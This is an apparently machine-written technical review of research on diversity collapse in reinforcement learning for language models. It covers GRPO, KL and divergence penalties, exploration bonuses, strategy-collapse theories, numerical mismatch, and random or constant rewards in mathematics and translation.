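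They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained for this purpose and used about 10,000 problems, keeping 200 of them for testing, with 256 attempts at each. GRPO without a KL penalty was much better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts and had the highest pass@256 of all the methods, but it gained less single-attempt accuracy than GRPO. With α = 0.999, the results were close to GRPO's and generally a little better.

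Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy, but the resulting models failed all 256 attempts at some other problems that the base model could solve. With α = 0.25, this happened on only three problems. On one test problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

An ordinary KL penalty also preserved variety when it was strong enough. GRPO with β = 0.1, a hundred times the value used for DeepSeek-R1, improved single-attempt accuracy with little loss of coverage, and again only three problems became unsolvable. Its coverage was still lower than with α = 0.25.

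The penalty worked less well for Huang and colleagues on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on a held-out test peaked, then continued with a penalty for leaving that best checkpoint. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed a decline in the score, while β = 1 prevented both decline and improvement. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but reduced the forward KL much less. This is consistent with a policy that mostly gives answers the checkpoint would have given, but has stopped giving some of them. However, held-out scores fell while training rewards kept rising, so overfitting to the training problems may account for some of the decline.

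Other work favours changing the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a remedy for falling pass@k, and Dymetman reports that its forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon versions improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target distribution over each group of sampled outputs and approximates the forward KL to it.

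GX-Chen and colleagues object that the usual contrast between the two directions holds only for models too rigid to match their target, because a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum either way. They are right about the optimum, but the policy in the α-DPG table can represent any distribution over the four answers, and the updates still differ greatly during training. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of the training path from that of a limited network. They propose raising α gradually during training to see whether the variety gained early survives. Their evidence also comes from one task and one base model, and without the cap the method is unstable at α of about 0.5 or less.

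With any of these objectives, the model still has to find right answers. If a theorem's only proof turns up once in a million samples from the base model, the filtered distribution gives that proof a probability of 1. But α-DPG trains the model on its own samples, as GRPO does, and the Lean runs made only about ten attempts per training problem, so they would be unlikely to find such a proof.

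## Adding exploration to training on mathematics problems

Exploration methods are meant to find answers that the model rarely produces. Mathematics problems with known answers are good for testing these methods because a program can check the model's final answer. The reward is then close to correct, and researchers can change how training explores without changing what counts as right.

The checker still has small flaws. It ignores the working, so a lucky guess scores as well as a sound argument, and it can reject a right answer for being in the wrong place. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a response as correct if any box in it contained the right answer, and this change alone raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Training therefore seems to teach the model, in part, where to put its answer.

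### Fewer answers, even to unsolved questions

Several groups have found that this kind of training raises pass@k when k is small but lowers it below the base model's when k is in the hundreds. Yue and colleagues (2025) used the decline to argue that reinforcement learning doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can do. Yuan and colleagues dispute that conclusion, though their own runs show the same decline.

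*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* treats the whole training run as a way of drawing samples, which helps show when the loss happens. Comparing only the base and finished models doesn't show this. The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B using GRPO with a KL penalty, on either 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset or 3,840 harder ones from the DAPO dataset. Each pass through the data added 16 attempts at every question, so the number of questions solved so far could be compared with the number the unchanged base model solved in the same number of attempts.

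At first, the model being trained solved new questions faster than the base model did. Then it slowed down, and by the end the base model had solved more questions.

This is odd, because a group with no right answers gives GRPO no update, apart from the KL penalty's pull back towards the base model. If questions didn't affect each other, the model would attempt the unsolved ones as the base model does, and could hardly do worse. But the trained models gave fewer different answers than the base model even to questions they had never solved. The paper calls this a transfer of diversity degradation, in which the model becomes more repetitive on questions it can solve and this repetitiveness spreads to the others.

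In these runs, exploration failure was partly a result of collapse. Suppose the base model answers a hard question correctly once in 200 attempts. It then has a 98% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 800 attempts. If a habit learned on easier questions cuts the rate to once in 2,000, that chance falls to 33%. Someone who looked only at the hard question would see a model that never tried the right answer, and might not realize that training on easier questions had contributed to the failure.

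The result also supports the earlier guess about the mathematics runs by Lochab and colleagues, that habits shared across problems can spread a loss of diversity from one problem to another. Each problem in those runs got too few attempts to cause collapse by itself.

### Rewarding answers that training has rarely seen

The standard way to keep a gambler from giving up on the better lever too soon is an upper confidence bound (UCB). It adds a bonus to each lever's average payout, and the bonus shrinks as the gambler pulls that lever more often. Counting how often a model produces each whole solution is impractical, because it almost never writes the same long text twice. Counting final answers is manageable, since the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with a large number of attempts.

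*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* therefore counts answers. If training has produced answer a to question x N(x, a) times, the bonus is

min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. An answer seen four times earns a bonus of 0.5, and one seen 100 times earns 0.1. The model could collect this bonus by writing its usual solution and then putting a random number in the box. To prevent this, the update changes the probability of the reasoning but not of the final answer that follows it.

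Training with the plain bonus solved more of the training questions than GRPO did, and the gain was larger on the harder dataset. But on test questions, it clearly improved results only for Llama trained on the easier dataset. The paper attributes this to the bonus being a poor fit for mathematics. A slot machine has to be played many times because its payouts are random, but a wrong answer to a mathematics question is always wrong, so the model needs to try it only once. Rewarding further tries may teach the model bad habits.

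Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra credit the first few times it appears and loses credit once it has appeared more than four times in training. This version had the best test results at every k in most settings. The reason isn't obvious, because a constant baseline doesn't change the average update, as the paper notes. The advantage may come from less noisy updates, or from a rule that switches the bonus off when every rollout in a group is right.

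A theoretical result in the paper helps explain the purpose of the bonus. It considers a bandit with K levers that lead to only m different outcomes, where K is enormous and m is small, just as a mathematics problem has many possible solutions but few final answers. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best lever from the start. Knowing that there are few outcomes isn't enough to reduce regret, which over T rounds can still be as large as the smaller of T and K, up to a constant. If learning about one lever carries over to others with the same outcome, a UCB-style method keeps regret to about √(mT log T). An algorithm with low regret soon chooses the best outcome nearly every time, so the theory guarantees a faster search but not varied answers at the end of training.

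### Penalising repeats within a group

The other method in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compares answers only within the current group of n rollouts, without using history. Each rollout gets a penalty of 1/n for every other rollout in the group that gave the same answer. If five rollouts in a group of eight answer 12, each of the five gets a penalty of 4/8.

During training, models with this penalty found fewer new answers and solved fewer questions than models with the count bonus. Their best test results were similar or slightly worse. By the end of training, however, they consistently had higher pass@k at large k, and in some settings the models with the count bonus did no better than plain GRPO at k = 8, 16 or 32.

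The numbers for Qwen on the harder dataset show the difference. They are averages over two runs, with groups of eight samples:

| Training method | Different answers, solved questions | Different answers, unsolved questions | Different answers, all questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 2.88 |
| Count bonus with a constant subtracted | 2.27 | 4.86 | 2.93 |
| Penalty for repeats | 2.28 | 5.39 | 3.23 |

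The count bonus alone didn't restore variety here. On unsolved questions, it produced 0.05 more distinct answers per group of eight than GRPO did, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The penalty added about 0.6 distinct answers per group.

The two methods differ in the capitals example because the count bonus shrinks as an answer is repeated. Suppose Paris scores 1.0, Rome and Oslo 0.9 and Sydney 0, and the count bonus has a coefficient of 1. While Rome is still new, its bonus is larger than the 0.1 gap between its score and that of Paris, so training favours it. After 100 draws, Rome's bonus has fallen to 0.1, which is too small to raise it above Paris, since Paris has a small bonus of its own. By then Rome has been well explored, and training is left to maximise ordinary expected reward.

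If Paris, Rome and Oslo all score 1, the count bonus evens out their totals over the whole run but doesn't require a mixture at any one time. The paper gives the extreme case of a model that fills each group with whichever answer it has given least often so far. Such a model might say only Paris on Monday and only Rome on Tuesday, and a user would get whichever answer it was giving when training stopped.

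The penalty for repeats lasts throughout training. Suppose its coefficient is set so that each answer's average penalty equals its own probability. With the scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and leaving out GRPO's rescaling, the optimal policy gives Paris a probability of 0.4 and Rome and Oslo 0.3 each. The reward after the penalty is then 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 for Paris and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for each of the others. This is one of the policy-dependent rewards described earlier. It is called exploration because it keeps the model trying different answers, but it does so by changing what training maximises.

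A mathematics question usually has only one right answer, so counting different final answers means counting wrong ones. In the table, the penalty widened the spread of guesses on questions the model couldn't solve. This is useful to someone who can check many attempts, because one of the guesses may be right, but it isn't the same as having several ways of solving a problem. Average token-level entropy in wrong solutions rose from 0.096 under GRPO to 0.153 with the penalty, although the runs varied a lot. In right solutions it rose only from 0.080 to 0.086, which is within the spread between runs.

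Other methods reward unfamiliar reasoning directly. Gao and colleagues (2025) use a bonus called random network distillation to encourage different solution texts. Such a bonus could in principle distinguish solutions that reach the same answer in different ways, which a bonus based on answer counts can't do.

Despite these results, the count bonus can still help with variety, since it generally gave better pass@k at large k than GRPO. Both methods also reduced the decline late in training seen under plain GRPO, where Llama did worse on the test questions after 700 steps than after 100.

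### Questions that no rollout solves

Sometimes the problem is too little exploration. The earlier remedies that redistribute credit among right answers can't help when a group of rollouts contains no right answers, or when a right answer has fallen below the sampling threshold.

The count bonus's success on the training questions is evidence that better search helps, and Yuan and colleagues provide more. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH questions with eight rollouts per question, and at every step sorted the questions by how many rollouts were correct. Each run updated the model only on questions with a fixed number of correct rollouts, either zero, one, four or eight.

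Training only on questions with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. The other runs tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops for the questions that the model solved more often.

A model can learn from a group of eight wrong answers if each scores −1 and no group average is subtracted, because training then pushes down whatever the model just wrote. Under GRPO, which subtracts the average, the model would learn nothing from such a group. Suppose the model gives wrong answer A with probability 0.6, wrong answer B with 0.3 and the right answer C with 0.01. Penalising one rollout of A lowers A's parameter by 0.4 (times the learning rate) and raises B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.01. Most of the benefit goes to B at first, as Wang and colleagues warned, but B then appears more often and gets penalised in turn. Training can therefore eliminate wrong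 answers without the model ever having produced C.

This run changed the exploration but not the definition of a right answer, and coverage improved. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that collapse explains every fall in pass@k.

### Harm from questions already solved

Yuan and colleagues emphasize the second half of the same experiment more than the first. They call an update overtraining if it can no longer improve the measure someone cares about but still concentrates the model's probability.

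Raising a question's success rate hardly changes pass@k once the model solves it fairly often, as the earlier example with k = 8 showed. With k = 256, a question with one right rollout in eight has an estimated success rate of 1/8, and its pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about 10^−15. Raising the rate further gains almost nothing. By this measure, nearly every useful update is on a question with no right rollout, but most of ordinary training is on other questions. In a run of 20 passes through the data, the share of questions with seven or eight right rollouts rose from 16% to 64%.

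Most of the benefit came in the first five passes. After that, success on the training questions rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on separate validation questions stayed at about 72%. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A model that solves a question once in a thousand attempts will occasionally solve it in a group of eight, but its pass@256 on that question is only 23%. Yuan and colleagues therefore overstate the calculation a little when they write that any question solved at least once in eight attempts is as good as certain to be solved in 256. Their training method allows for such lucky results by treating the success rate as unknown. It starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely, then averages the benefit over the rates that fit the observed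 result. With eight rollouts and the main experiments' setting of k = 16, a question gets a weight of 6 if no rollout is correct, 2.1 if one is, 0.7 if two are and 0.2 if three are. Questions with four or more correct rollouts get no update.

They called the method Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) and combined it with an existing technique that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones. REINFORCE in the table is the plain policy gradient, with a score of 1 for right and −1 for wrong:

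| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the first three, BBG avoided the usual loss of coverage but barely improved on the base model. The seemingly large gain on AIME 2025, a US competition, is only three of its 30 questions. BBG also had somewhat lower single-attempt accuracy than GRPO, whose pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 39.6%.

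Stopping earlier also recovered much of the loss. With the existing technique alone, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.4% after five passes and 73.7% after 20, against 78.5% for the base model. Pass@1 was 2.2 points lower after five passes than after 20. Stopping early adds no exploration, so a lack of exploration can't be the only cause of the damage in the last 15 passes.

The findings fit well with the transfer effect. Updates on solved questions make the model more repetitive, and the repetition spreads to questions where it still needed variety. But transfer is also a problem for the theory. Yuan and colleagues followed benchmark questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that ordinary training made some of them solvable early on. They offer this as evidence against Yue and colleagues, since pass@256 could fall despite real gains if the losses were larger.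 None of these questions were in the training set, so the model must have learned to solve them from other questions, most of which it could already solve sometimes. Updates on solved questions evidently can extend what a model solves elsewhere, at least for a while, even if they can't improve pass@256 on the questions themselves.

Some of the new solutions could also be luck. A question that the model solves once in 500 attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and may then count as newly solvable in the next test even though the model's chance of solving it has not changed. Yuan and colleagues analyse this noise in an appendix, but the run restricted to unsolved questions is more direct evidence that training can raise coverage. All of this evidence comes from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues also expect collapse to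 have other causes.

### A sudden fall in accuracy

In the results discussed so far, single-attempt accuracy rose or held roughly steady while variety fell. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, however, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report that their models improved for a while, then abruptly lost accuracy. This happened in two model families, Qwen and Phi, and with five training recipes: GRPO, two of its variants (DAPO and GSPO), and GRPO with either a KL penalty or a penalty based on the related Jensen–Shannon divergence.

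They blame a loss of strategies. A strategy in their theory is a set of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. Write U_i for the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make solution i more likely. Reinforcing solution j with credit A_j and learning rate η changes the log-probability of solution i by about

η A_j (U_i · U_j)

If the product U_i · U_j is positive, rewarding one solution also makes the other more likely. Solutions belong to the same strategy if they are linked in this way and respond almost identically to updates on all the others. This definition doesn't use the meaning of the solutions, but it matched human ideas of a method fairly well. When another language model sorted correct solutions to MATH-500 problems by method, pairs that used the same method were much more strongly linked than pairs that didn't.

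The argument has two parts. One theorem states that, while accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, training will very probably move almost all the probability for a given question onto a single strategy. A second theorem states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy, growing as

m N^(P − γ)

where m is the number of strategies per question, N the number of test questions, P the accuracy and γ the chance that an answer to one question would also be right for another. Training keeps removing strategies while accuracy keeps requiring them, so according to Huang and colleagues something has to give, and accuracy collapses.

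The theorems assume a tiny learning rate, long solutions, and a number of steps no greater than one divided by the learning rate. These assumptions are reasonable for the experiments, which used a learning rate of one millionth and solutions of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The proof also assumes that each strategy's average credit stays fixed while the probabilities change, which is harder to accept because the credit changes as the model improves. Sinha and colleagues' argument for exponential collapse had the same weakness.

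A more serious assumption is that no two strategies earn exactly the same credit. The proof treats ties as having probability zero, but under GRPO with a 0/1 reward, two methods that always reach the right answer are exactly tied, so the objective favours neither. The theorem's conclusion is plausible when methods differ in reliability, as real ones do. If algebra works 95% of the time and trial and error works 90%, algebra has the higher expected reward, for the reason given in the first thought experiment.

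But in that case, concentrating on algebra makes the model more accurate on the questions it trains on, since one good method per question is enough for a perfect score. Concentration lowers accuracy only if the surviving strategy is a bad one for many questions. Concentrating on algebra also doesn't clearly violate the second theorem. If strategies are counted separately for each question, as the definition suggests, 30 competition questions with one strategy each have 30 in total. The formula gives about 17 for four initial strategies per question and an accuracy of 43%, and it omits a constant of unspecified size.

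Huang and colleagues suggest how this might happen. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, training favours methods that help across the whole dataset, such as brute calculation, and can suppress a correct method that works only in a few cases. A model could then do well on most of its training questions but fail test questions that need the suppressed method. This is plausible, though it would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one.

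### Which accuracy fell

The accuracy in these reports is on test benchmarks that the models didn't train on. If test accuracy falls while the average training reward keeps rising, the model is still improving on its training objective but has stopped generalising. If the training reward falls as well, the model is moving away from the maximum of expected reward. Distribution collapse in the sense of the first thought experiment can't explain that, because a fully collapsed policy is at that maximum, so something must have gone wrong with the optimisation.

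Two example outputs from collapsed models suggest that the optimisation is at fault. In one, the model had to find the eighth term of a geometric sequence. It used the right formula and correctly calculated 273375/703125, but then simplified this to 9/25 instead of 243/625.

The other was a physics question about the energies of two particles. The model reached the right option but kept checking it, rederiving the result with a general formula, a non-relativistic approximation and a Lorentz factor, then considering the neutrino's mass. It used a wide range of methods, even though it is supposed to have lost that range. Endless checking would presumably also reduce reward during training, because a solution that hit the maximum length before giving an answer would miss even the 0.1 awarded for a wrong answer in the required format. The question also came from GPQA, a multiple-choice science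 benchmark that Huang and colleagues exempt from their theory because so many of its questions share the same four possible answers.

Two examples can't settle the matter, and Huang and colleagues also report that probing their models with prompts showed distinct strategies becoming harder to reach. Their strongest evidence, however, comes from an experiment that separates trying different methods from preserving them. Before training, another language model wrote four suggested approaches to every question, and each approach guided its own group of rollouts. Their full method, Mesh Learning, added a penalty when some approaches gained probability faster than others. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four attempts per question:

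| Training method | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with suggested approaches | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

Making the model try four approaches did not improve accuracy by itself. Its scores equal plain GRPO's to the first decimal place on three benchmarks, which is a strange coincidence for separately trained models. Accuracy improved with the penalty, which changes the objective. This agrees with the comparison between count bonuses and penalties for repeats, although here the measure was accuracy and the variety was in methods.

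The variety that survived was modest. In the sequence example, three of ten rollouts from the finished model took one approach and seven took another. Both approaches used the same formula and differed mainly in whether they simplified before or after multiplying. Solutions within each approach were more than 95% similar.

### Numerical error as a fourth cause

A sudden loss of accuracy can also come from the training software. Large training runs usually use one program to generate rollouts and another to calculate updates, because each is fast at its own task. Huang and colleagues used SGLang for sampling and PyTorch's FSDP2 for training. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Yuan and colleagues, for example, sampled in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant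 digits.

A small difference per token can become a large one over a whole solution. Suppose the two programs disagree by 0.001 in the log-probability of each token. If the signs of the errors are random, the probability of an 8,192-token solution will typically be off by about 9%. If the errors all have the same sign, it will be off by a factor of about 3,600. The samples then no longer come from the policy that training is updating, and, as the uniform-sampling example showed, uncorrected samples from another distribution can change what training optimizes for. Rounding errors, overly large steps and the sampling mismatch can all make accuracy fall even when the reward is correct, exploration is adequate and the objective's maximum is far from the policy that training produces.

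Huang and colleagues take the failure of all five recipes as a sign that current training objectives share a limitation. But the recipes also shared their software, learning rate and small reward for formatting, so a fault in any of these could have produced the same pattern. However, Mesh Learning ran on the same software and stayed stable, and other groups have also reported late collapses. A purely numerical explanation would have to account for why balancing the strategies prevented the collapse. Balancing might, for instance, have kept the updates smaller or the model closer to its starting point.

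The warning signal measures how closely the rollouts in a group pull the model's outputs in the same direction. Its value is about 1 when the rollouts are unrelated and 16 when all 16 are identical, and the warning triggers at 1.013. The signal rose before accuracy fell, which is useful to anyone running an expensive job. But it doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a numerical fault could also make the rollouts alike by pushing them all into the same loop.

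Two easy measurements would help more: the average training reward around the time of the fall, and the probabilities that the sampling and training programs assign to the same rollouts. If the reward drops just as the two sets of probabilities diverge, the software is the more likely cause. If the probabilities agree and the training reward keeps rising while test accuracy falls, the strategy theory becomes much more plausible.

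## A reward that carries no information

If every output scores 1, no output is best and the scorer can't rank any of them wrongly. If a policy still narrows under this reward, the cause must be how training updates it. Machine translation researchers ran this test well before the current interest in reasoning models.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English translation system with a reward based on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. Training raised the system's BLEU score on separate test sentences from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score reached 30.72.

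They suspected that much of the gain came from a "peakiness effect", in which probability moves to the tokens that were already most likely. To isolate it, they simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from probabilities produced by a real translation model. They applied one constant-reward update to each of 10,000 such distributions. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and the ten most likely tokens gained probability far more often than they lost it. Entropy fell much further in the full translation system, from 3.45 to 2.82, but that run used the BLEU reward, which may have caused some of the fall.

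The same paper contains a clear case of exploration failure. In a second simulation, the best token scored 2, the other tokens in the initial top ten scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable.

### Why a zero gradient can still move the policy

With a constant reward c, expected reward is c for every policy, so its gradient is zero. The update rule gives the same result on average:

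Σ π(x) c ∇ log π(x) = c Σ ∇π(x) = c ∇(1) = 0

Training works from a finite sample, though, and without a baseline it pushes up whatever was drawn. In the capitals example, each answer's parameter changes by

η c (share of the sample − probability)

Suppose a group has four answers of Paris, two of Rome, two of Sydney and none of Oslo. With c = 1 and a learning rate η of 1, the changes are 0 for Paris, +0.05 for Rome, −0.10 for Oslo and +0.05 for Sydney. Rome gains on Oslo only because Rome happened to come up more often than expected.

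Smaller samples make the effect stronger. Here are three updates with one draw each, a learning rate of 1 and Paris drawn every time:

| Draws so far | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Sydney |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Paris | 0.664 | 0.132 | 0.073 | 0.132 |
| Paris, Paris | 0.757 | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| Paris, Paris, Paris | 0.812 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.072 |

This sequence has a 25% chance of happening. If the first draw had been Sydney instead, Sydney would have become the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.44.

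Averaged over the four possible first draws, the changes to each parameter cancel out, but the policy still loses variety, with entropy falling from 1.22 to 1.13. The updates also get smaller as the policy narrows. When Paris has probability 0.99, another draw of Paris moves its parameter by only 0.01, so once one answer has nearly all the probability, the policy tends to stay there. A similar process in biology is genetic drift, in which a gene variant can disappear from a small population by chance even if it does no harm.

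As in the earlier amplification loop, an answer that stops being drawn keeps losing probability, and a single draw does little to restore it. If Oslo's probability has fallen to 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, drawing it once raises its odds relative to Paris by about 2%, so Oslo is effectively gone in a run of limited length.

GRPO doesn't narrow the policy when the reward is constant, because a group with equal scores produces no update. The other estimator does narrow it, even though the objective and the samples are the same.

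### A reply from machine translation

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two settings. In one, the system had already learned from the kind of text used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it came from a different domain and had more to learn. The table shows BLEU scores and the relative rise in the average probability of the most likely token:

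| Reward | BLEU, familiar text | Rise in top token | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |

In the new domain, the constant reward concentrated the distribution more than the informative rewards did, but it did not improve BLEU. The paper reports that scores fell during this run, so the unchanged 20.35 is presumably the score of the starting checkpoint, which was kept as the best. A learning rate ten times smaller prevented the drop but gained only 0.09 BLEU.

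This is good evidence against the idea that peakiness explains the gains from reinforcement learning. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that the constant reward looked so successful in the earlier experiment because no reward could have produced much gain on familiar text. Their results don't refute the narrowing itself, which was very large in one of the two settings.

In the new domain, raising the sampling temperature increased exploration by making unlikely tokens more likely. This made the distribution less peaked but lowered the translations' BLEU score from 22.62 to 21.58. A lower temperature raised the score to 23.82.

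### Random rewards on mathematics problems

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with a reward decided by a coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

A random reward differs from a constant one because the scores within a group vary, so GRPO still updates the model. When Shao and colleagues made the reward constant by setting the chance of a reward to zero, the model didn't change. Random scores are independent of the answers, so every policy has the same expected reward of 0.5. Many of the rewarded answers are right, but just as many right answers score below the group average, and training pushes those down.

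(They also got a gain of 24.1 points by rewarding particular wrong answers. That reward does carry information, since many of those answers were close to the right ones.)

Much of the gain from random rewards seems to come from the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did this in 65% of solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Of the solutions with code, 61% were correct, compared with only about a third of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose as high as 95.6%.

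Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Concentrating on one method therefore helps only a model that is good at it. Random rewards usually gave Llama and OLMo models little or no benefit, and sometimes made them worse.

### The dispute over clipping

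Random pushes should cancel out on average, so a consistent rise in one habit needs an explanation. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is *clipping*, a limit on updates in GRPO. The algorithm often takes several steps on one batch of rollouts, and clipping stops it from pushing a token up once the token's probability has risen by a set fraction, typically 20%. A token at 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6 within a batch, while a token at 0.01 stops at 0.012. In their account, clipping blocks some upward pushes but not the matching downward ones, which favours whatever the model already tends to write.

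They tested this by removing clipping in three ways, two of which took only one step per batch. None of these runs reproduced the rise in accuracy and code use within 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved or got worse by chance. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The version revised in February 2026 names clipping as the explanation and says that such gains don't reflect real improvements in capability.

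Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blame the algorithm. They trained the same kind of model on random rewards with four methods. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient closely. It rose or fell considerably with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that also clips. With GRPO, the direction depended on the seed. In a two-armed bandit with equally good arms, GRPO favoured whichever arm the policy was more likely to choose at the start, while the plain policy gradient had no such bias.

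This doesn't contradict the Paris table. Drift can move a single run towards any answer, including Sydney, but it averages out across runs. Clipping, on this account, is a bias that pushes many runs in the same direction.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the reverse for accuracy. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often improved accuracy when clipping was off and could lower it when clipping was on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary terms contributed at least 17 times as much to the update as clipping did. They agree, however, that clipping concentrates the policy, since entropy fell steadily in the runs with clipping and rose in the runs without it.

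Their theory for a policy with two options explains why entropy can rise. Without clipping, random rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if the probability is higher. Whether an uninformative reward narrows or broadens a policy therefore depends on the policy's initial probabilities as well as the algorithm.

Their explanation for the gains in accuracy is less convincing. They measure how much credit right answers lose when random rewards replace correct ones. If n of G rollouts are right, the average loss is

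n(G − n)/G

For a group of 16, n(G − n)/G is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so they argue that stronger models are harmed less and are more likely to improve. But n(G − n)/G also equals the credit that right answers would have received from correct rewards, so the average credit left over is zero, however strong the model is. The formula may explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they would get better.

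The two groups' results on clipping are hard to reconcile. The groups used different software and prompts, and results vary so much between seeds that a few runs may not establish the direction of the effect. Both groups agree, however, that clipping can make a policy more concentrated when the reward carries no information about quality.

### Problems the model had already seen

Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word.

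They then generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. Correct rewards improved the model steadily on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Similarly, *Spurious Rewards* reported a much clearer advantage for correct rewards on AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended.

Part of the apparent gain also comes from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy, so training could recover accuracy just by adapting the model to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores reported in a list of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones.

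Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. As training went on, Qwen assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the full texts. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The researchers traced the effect to a group of layers in the middle of the network, and could raise or lower accuracy on the contaminated problems by adjusting particular neurons there. This is strong evidence that training can bring out memorised answers, though the probabilities were measured on checkpoints trained with incorrect rewards rather than random ones.

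Memorisation probably doesn't explain all the gains from uninformative rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. Chen and colleagues used random rewards to raise the MATH-500 accuracy of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the run became unstable. They argue that contamination can't explain this gain, although they also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and its teacher. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the problems, didn't gain in the same way. Contamination therefore doesn't seem sufficient to produce the gains, but it may still be necessary for some of them.

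*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and treats the question as open. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the ICML machine-learning conference recommends that researchers include runs with uninformative rewards as a control. If random rewards produce most of an improvement, researchers can learn little from it about the reward being tested.

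### Drift alongside a useful reward

These experiments show that an update rule can concentrate a policy even when the reward carries no information, but not how much of the narrowing in ordinary training has this cause. The evidence from Kiegeland and Kreutzer's comparison is mixed, because the constant reward caused almost none of the usual narrowing on familiar text and more than the usual amount in the new domain.

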